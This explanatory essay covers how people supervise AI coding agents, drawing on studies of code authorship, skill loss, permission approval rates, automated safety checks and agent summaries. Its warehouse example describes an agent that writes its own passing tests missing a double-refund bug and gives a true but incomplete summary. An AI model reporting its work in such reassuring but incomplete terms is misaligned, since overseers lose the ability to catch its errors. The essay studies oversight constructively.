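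## Programmers and office workers who supervise AI agents

Software companies need no approval to change how they divide work, unlike airlines, which would have to show that a lone pilot is as safe as two. By late 2026, many programmers mainly supervised AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. The agents write code, test it and draft documents, while people specify what they want, direct the work and review the results. This arrangement is more specialised than having one programmer do everything. It also gives the agents more autonomy, because they make most of the decisions within their part of the job. Studies of these agents rarely separate specialisation from autonomy.

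### Who writes the code and who decides

Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, took the share in its headline from the AI company's filing for its stock market listing. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Google DeepMind also uses AI to write most of its production code. But about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt (2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

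These figures are compatible, because the first measures who wrote the code and the second measures whether a person was involved. Someone who types a one-sentence instruction for a thousand-line change is involved. Google's figure for AI-written code, 75% in April, covers code that engineers had to approve, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). None of these numbers measures how well the engineers understood what they approved.

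Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made which decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages are approximate because a model attributed the decisions by reading the transcripts. The study left out sessions that ran without a person in the conversation, where people presumably decided less.

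A typical session had about four prompts from the user. The agent responded to each with around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, so a user who read everything would read nearly 10,000 words per session. The share of sessions spent on data analysis and writing documents, rather than programming, rose from about 10% to 20% over the period.

### One change from request to release

Suppose the warehouse wants to let customers cancel an order until the robot starts picking it. A programmer gives the job to an agent, which proposes a *plan*: add a cancel button, mark the order as cancelled and refund the customer. The programmer reads the plan in a minute and approves it. The plan doesn't cover what happens if a customer cancels twice, and readers easily overlook such omissions.

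The agent then makes *choices* that the plan left open. It finds two existing refund functions and uses the newer one, which doesn't check whether the customer has already had a refund. Meanwhile, it asks the programmer for permission to run thirty commands. The programmer can read and approve every one without learning that there were two refund functions, so the agent's work is opaque despite the steady stream of messages.

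The agent then writes the tests as well. They check that a customer who clicks "cancel" once gets one refund, and they all pass. No test covers a double click, because the agent that missed the problem in the code also chose what to test.

The last difficulty is the *volume to review*. The agent has changed 1,200 lines, and a programmer who reads 400 lines an hour would need three hours to review them. According to the accompanying summary, customers can now cancel orders until picking starts, and all 48 tests pass. Both statements are true. The programmer skims a few files and approves the change.

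A week later, the warehouse discovers that some customers have had two refunds. The programmer has to find the fault in code they approved without following how it worked. At Anthropic's rate of growth, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. Reading them at the same pace would take over eleven hours, so the engineer could no longer read everything.

### What people stop doing

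Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. Participants had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, with prizes that depended on both quantity and quality. The partners shared a workspace where both could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images. The agent could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Nobody told participants what kind of partner they had, but nearly all of those with an agent recognised that it was one.

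People who worked with an AI agent each submitted 50% more ads than people who worked with another person. Pairs of people still produced more in total, but used twice as much human labour. By a rough calculation, a pair produced about eight ads for every six from a person with an agent. People with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages. A larger share of their messages was about the task, and a smaller share was social. They had moved from writing towards giving instructions, although nobody had assigned them that role.

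They still wrote some of the text. The agents produced 58% of it, measured in characters, while a partner in a human pair necessarily averages 50%. The 73% figure counts separate edits, and a person typing makes many more of those than an agent that inserts whole sentences.

Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they got almost five million views. The two kinds of team did about equally well on click rates, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report. The human-AI teams' ads were also more alike, which could matter to a company that wants a range of ideas.

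The experiment didn't measure awareness, and fewer edits don't necessarily mean that people knew less. An ad is a picture and a few lines of text, so a person can read all of it before submitting it, which someone who supervises an agent in the same way can't do with a 1,200-line change. The experiment also had no group of people working alone, so it doesn't show how much the agent added to what one person could do. It used GPT-4o in 2024, and newer agents may do better on images.

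### What programmers learn

Anyone who has to find a fault in an agent's code needs to understand the tools the agent used. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people gain this understanding when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

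The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 65%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). (The paper describes the difference as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%.) The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI probably learned this skill during the tasks, where they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

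The AI saved little time. Participants averaged about 23 minutes with it and 25 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39), though four people without AI didn't finish the second task. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. In an earlier trial with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, but mainly because the others struggled with ordinary Python. The researchers added Python hints to the main study, and most of the advantage disappeared.

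Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
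| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored as well as those without AI and took slightly less time on average. But the groups were very small and participants chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The people who delegated everything finished five or six minutes faster than the group without AI. They would lose that time if their weaker understanding made them take six minutes longer to fix a single later fault.

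The assistant only answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which do more of the work without anyone having to think of a question. The quiz also tested knowledge of the library, not whether participants knew what was in their own programs, so it is more a measure of readiness to take over than of current awareness.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. Once AI help was removed, people who had asked for it did worse than those who had not. People also asked more often when help cost them less. Those who found the puzzles hard may have been the most likely to ask, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

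Companies may not notice such a loss from the work itself. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site, points out that two people with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted output. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that expertise still helps. In its sessions, people whom the model rated as novices reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those it rated intermediate or better. When something went wrong, novices gave up in 19% of sessions and the others in 5–7%. These results show the value of existing expertise, but, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues, usage data reveal much less about whether the next generation is acquiring any.

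### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

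Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. This drop fits Bainbridge's point about monitoring, though part of it may occur because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But even if programmers protecting their own data refused three times as many, they would still approve more than half.

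An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default in place of individual approvals. This gives the agent more autonomy without changing the division of tasks. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The user then has to make decisions when something unusual is happening, perhaps after an hour of paying no attention. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company sells the agent and benefits if people can leave it running, so an independent replication of the experiment would be useful.

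Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

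Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the work and step in when needed. The reasons for interrupting partly support that. In 32% of cases, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, which requires some idea of what the agent is doing. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without following the work. An agent that never stops for permission also gives people more occasions to interrupt it. The data include only problems that people noticed, so they can't show how many were missed.

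People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder to follow. They had some involvement in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's programming interface, compared with 67% of the actions on complex tasks.

### Ways to keep the programmer informed

Users give more attention to approving a plan than to approving commands. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, but only 3% of its requests for permission. A plan concerns what to build, which people mostly decide anyway, and they review it once rather than thirty times. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they found. People may also remember a plan less well if they approve it than if they make it. In the Lego workshop, the participants who knew most about past work had allocated the jobs themselves.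 A programmer could write the first outline and have the agent fill in the details.

*Questions from the agent* can cover choices that a plan leaves open. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). The programmer would have learned what they needed to know from a question about which refund function to use. But an agent asks only if it recognises that it has a choice to make, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments. Someone who supervises five agents may also start answering questions as automatically as they used to approve commands.

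*Smaller changes* let the programmer correct the refund function before the agent builds anything on it, and leave fewer places to search if something breaks. They don't reduce the reading, since six changes of 200 lines take as long to read as one of 1,200. They also need six approvals instead of one, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people read less carefully as requests accumulate. Splitting a change probably helps only if each part is worth a separate decision.

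*Focusing review on the risky parts* saves the most time. If 80 of the 1,200 lines handle money, the programmer can read those in 12 minutes and skim the rest. The automated check supports the idea that software can pick out dangerous actions better than a tired person. But those commands were obviously dangerous, whereas the refund function looks harmless until someone asks what a second click would do. Fixed rules set by people, such as reading every change that affects payments, personal data or deletion, would therefore be safer than letting the agent decide which of its own lines are risky.

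None of these measurements shows whether the programmer would repair the double refund faster. On the available evidence, plans and questions are the most promising ways to keep people involved in decisions, and approving every command is the least promising.

### Does a summary inform people or reassure them?

A programmer can read a summary in a minute and learn what changed, such as that customers can now cancel orders. The summary also makes the change feel familiar, but that feeling may be all it gives a programmer who later has to repair the code. Players in the blocks game felt better informed when an agent explained itself but were no faster, so a programmer's satisfaction with a summary is poor evidence that the summary helps.

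The coding experiment offers weak evidence that explanations help when people ask for them and think about them. The two programmers who had the AI write the code and then questioned it scored 86%, while the four who only had it write the code scored 39%. An automatic summary doesn't require people to ask or think, and it can't include problems the agent didn't notice.

An experiment could test whether an agent's summary of a code change informs programmers or only reassures them. Researchers would randomly give programmers the summary, the code or both, allow everyone the same amount of time, and ask how well they understood the change. The programmers would then answer factual questions, such as what happens if a customer cancels twice, and repair a fault. If the summary raised their confidence but not their scores, it would be doing harm by discouraging them from checking.

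Until someone runs such a test, a summary is probably more useful if it lists the agent's choices, the alternatives it rejected and the cases the tests don't cover, with links to the relevant lines. A line such as "Used the newer refund function; did not test repeated cancellations" would take five seconds to read and give the programmer something to question.

### When checking the result is enough

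People don't need to follow every step if they can check the outcome. Programmers have long relied on compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Anthropic similarly argues that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve each action. In the warehouse, the payment system could refuse any refund that exceeds what the customer paid. This would stop the double refund even if the programmer knew nothing about the code. Such a check reduces the harm that awareness could prevent, so by the break-even calculation, awareness is worth less time.

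The check has to be independent of the agent's own understanding, or it will repeat the agent's mistakes, and it has to happen before any damage is done. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. But if each action in a forty-action session independently had that chance of being irreversible, more than a quarter of such sessions would include at least one irreversible action. These actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make it easier to require a person's approval for them.

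A failed check also doesn't fix the underlying error. The payment system can report that it refused a second refund, but someone still has to work out why the software requested it. If the agent can't, a programmer must, and the people who had learned with AI were weakest at finding errors.

Much office work has no equivalent of a payment limit. Suppose a manager asks an agent why the warehouse's sales fell last quarter. The agent leaves out returned goods, compares the remaining sales with prices and concludes that a price rise caused the fall. The figures add up, but no test can confirm the explanation, and the manager may cut prices for three months before finding out that it was wrong. The manager needs to know that the agent left out the returns, but doesn't need to see every calculation.
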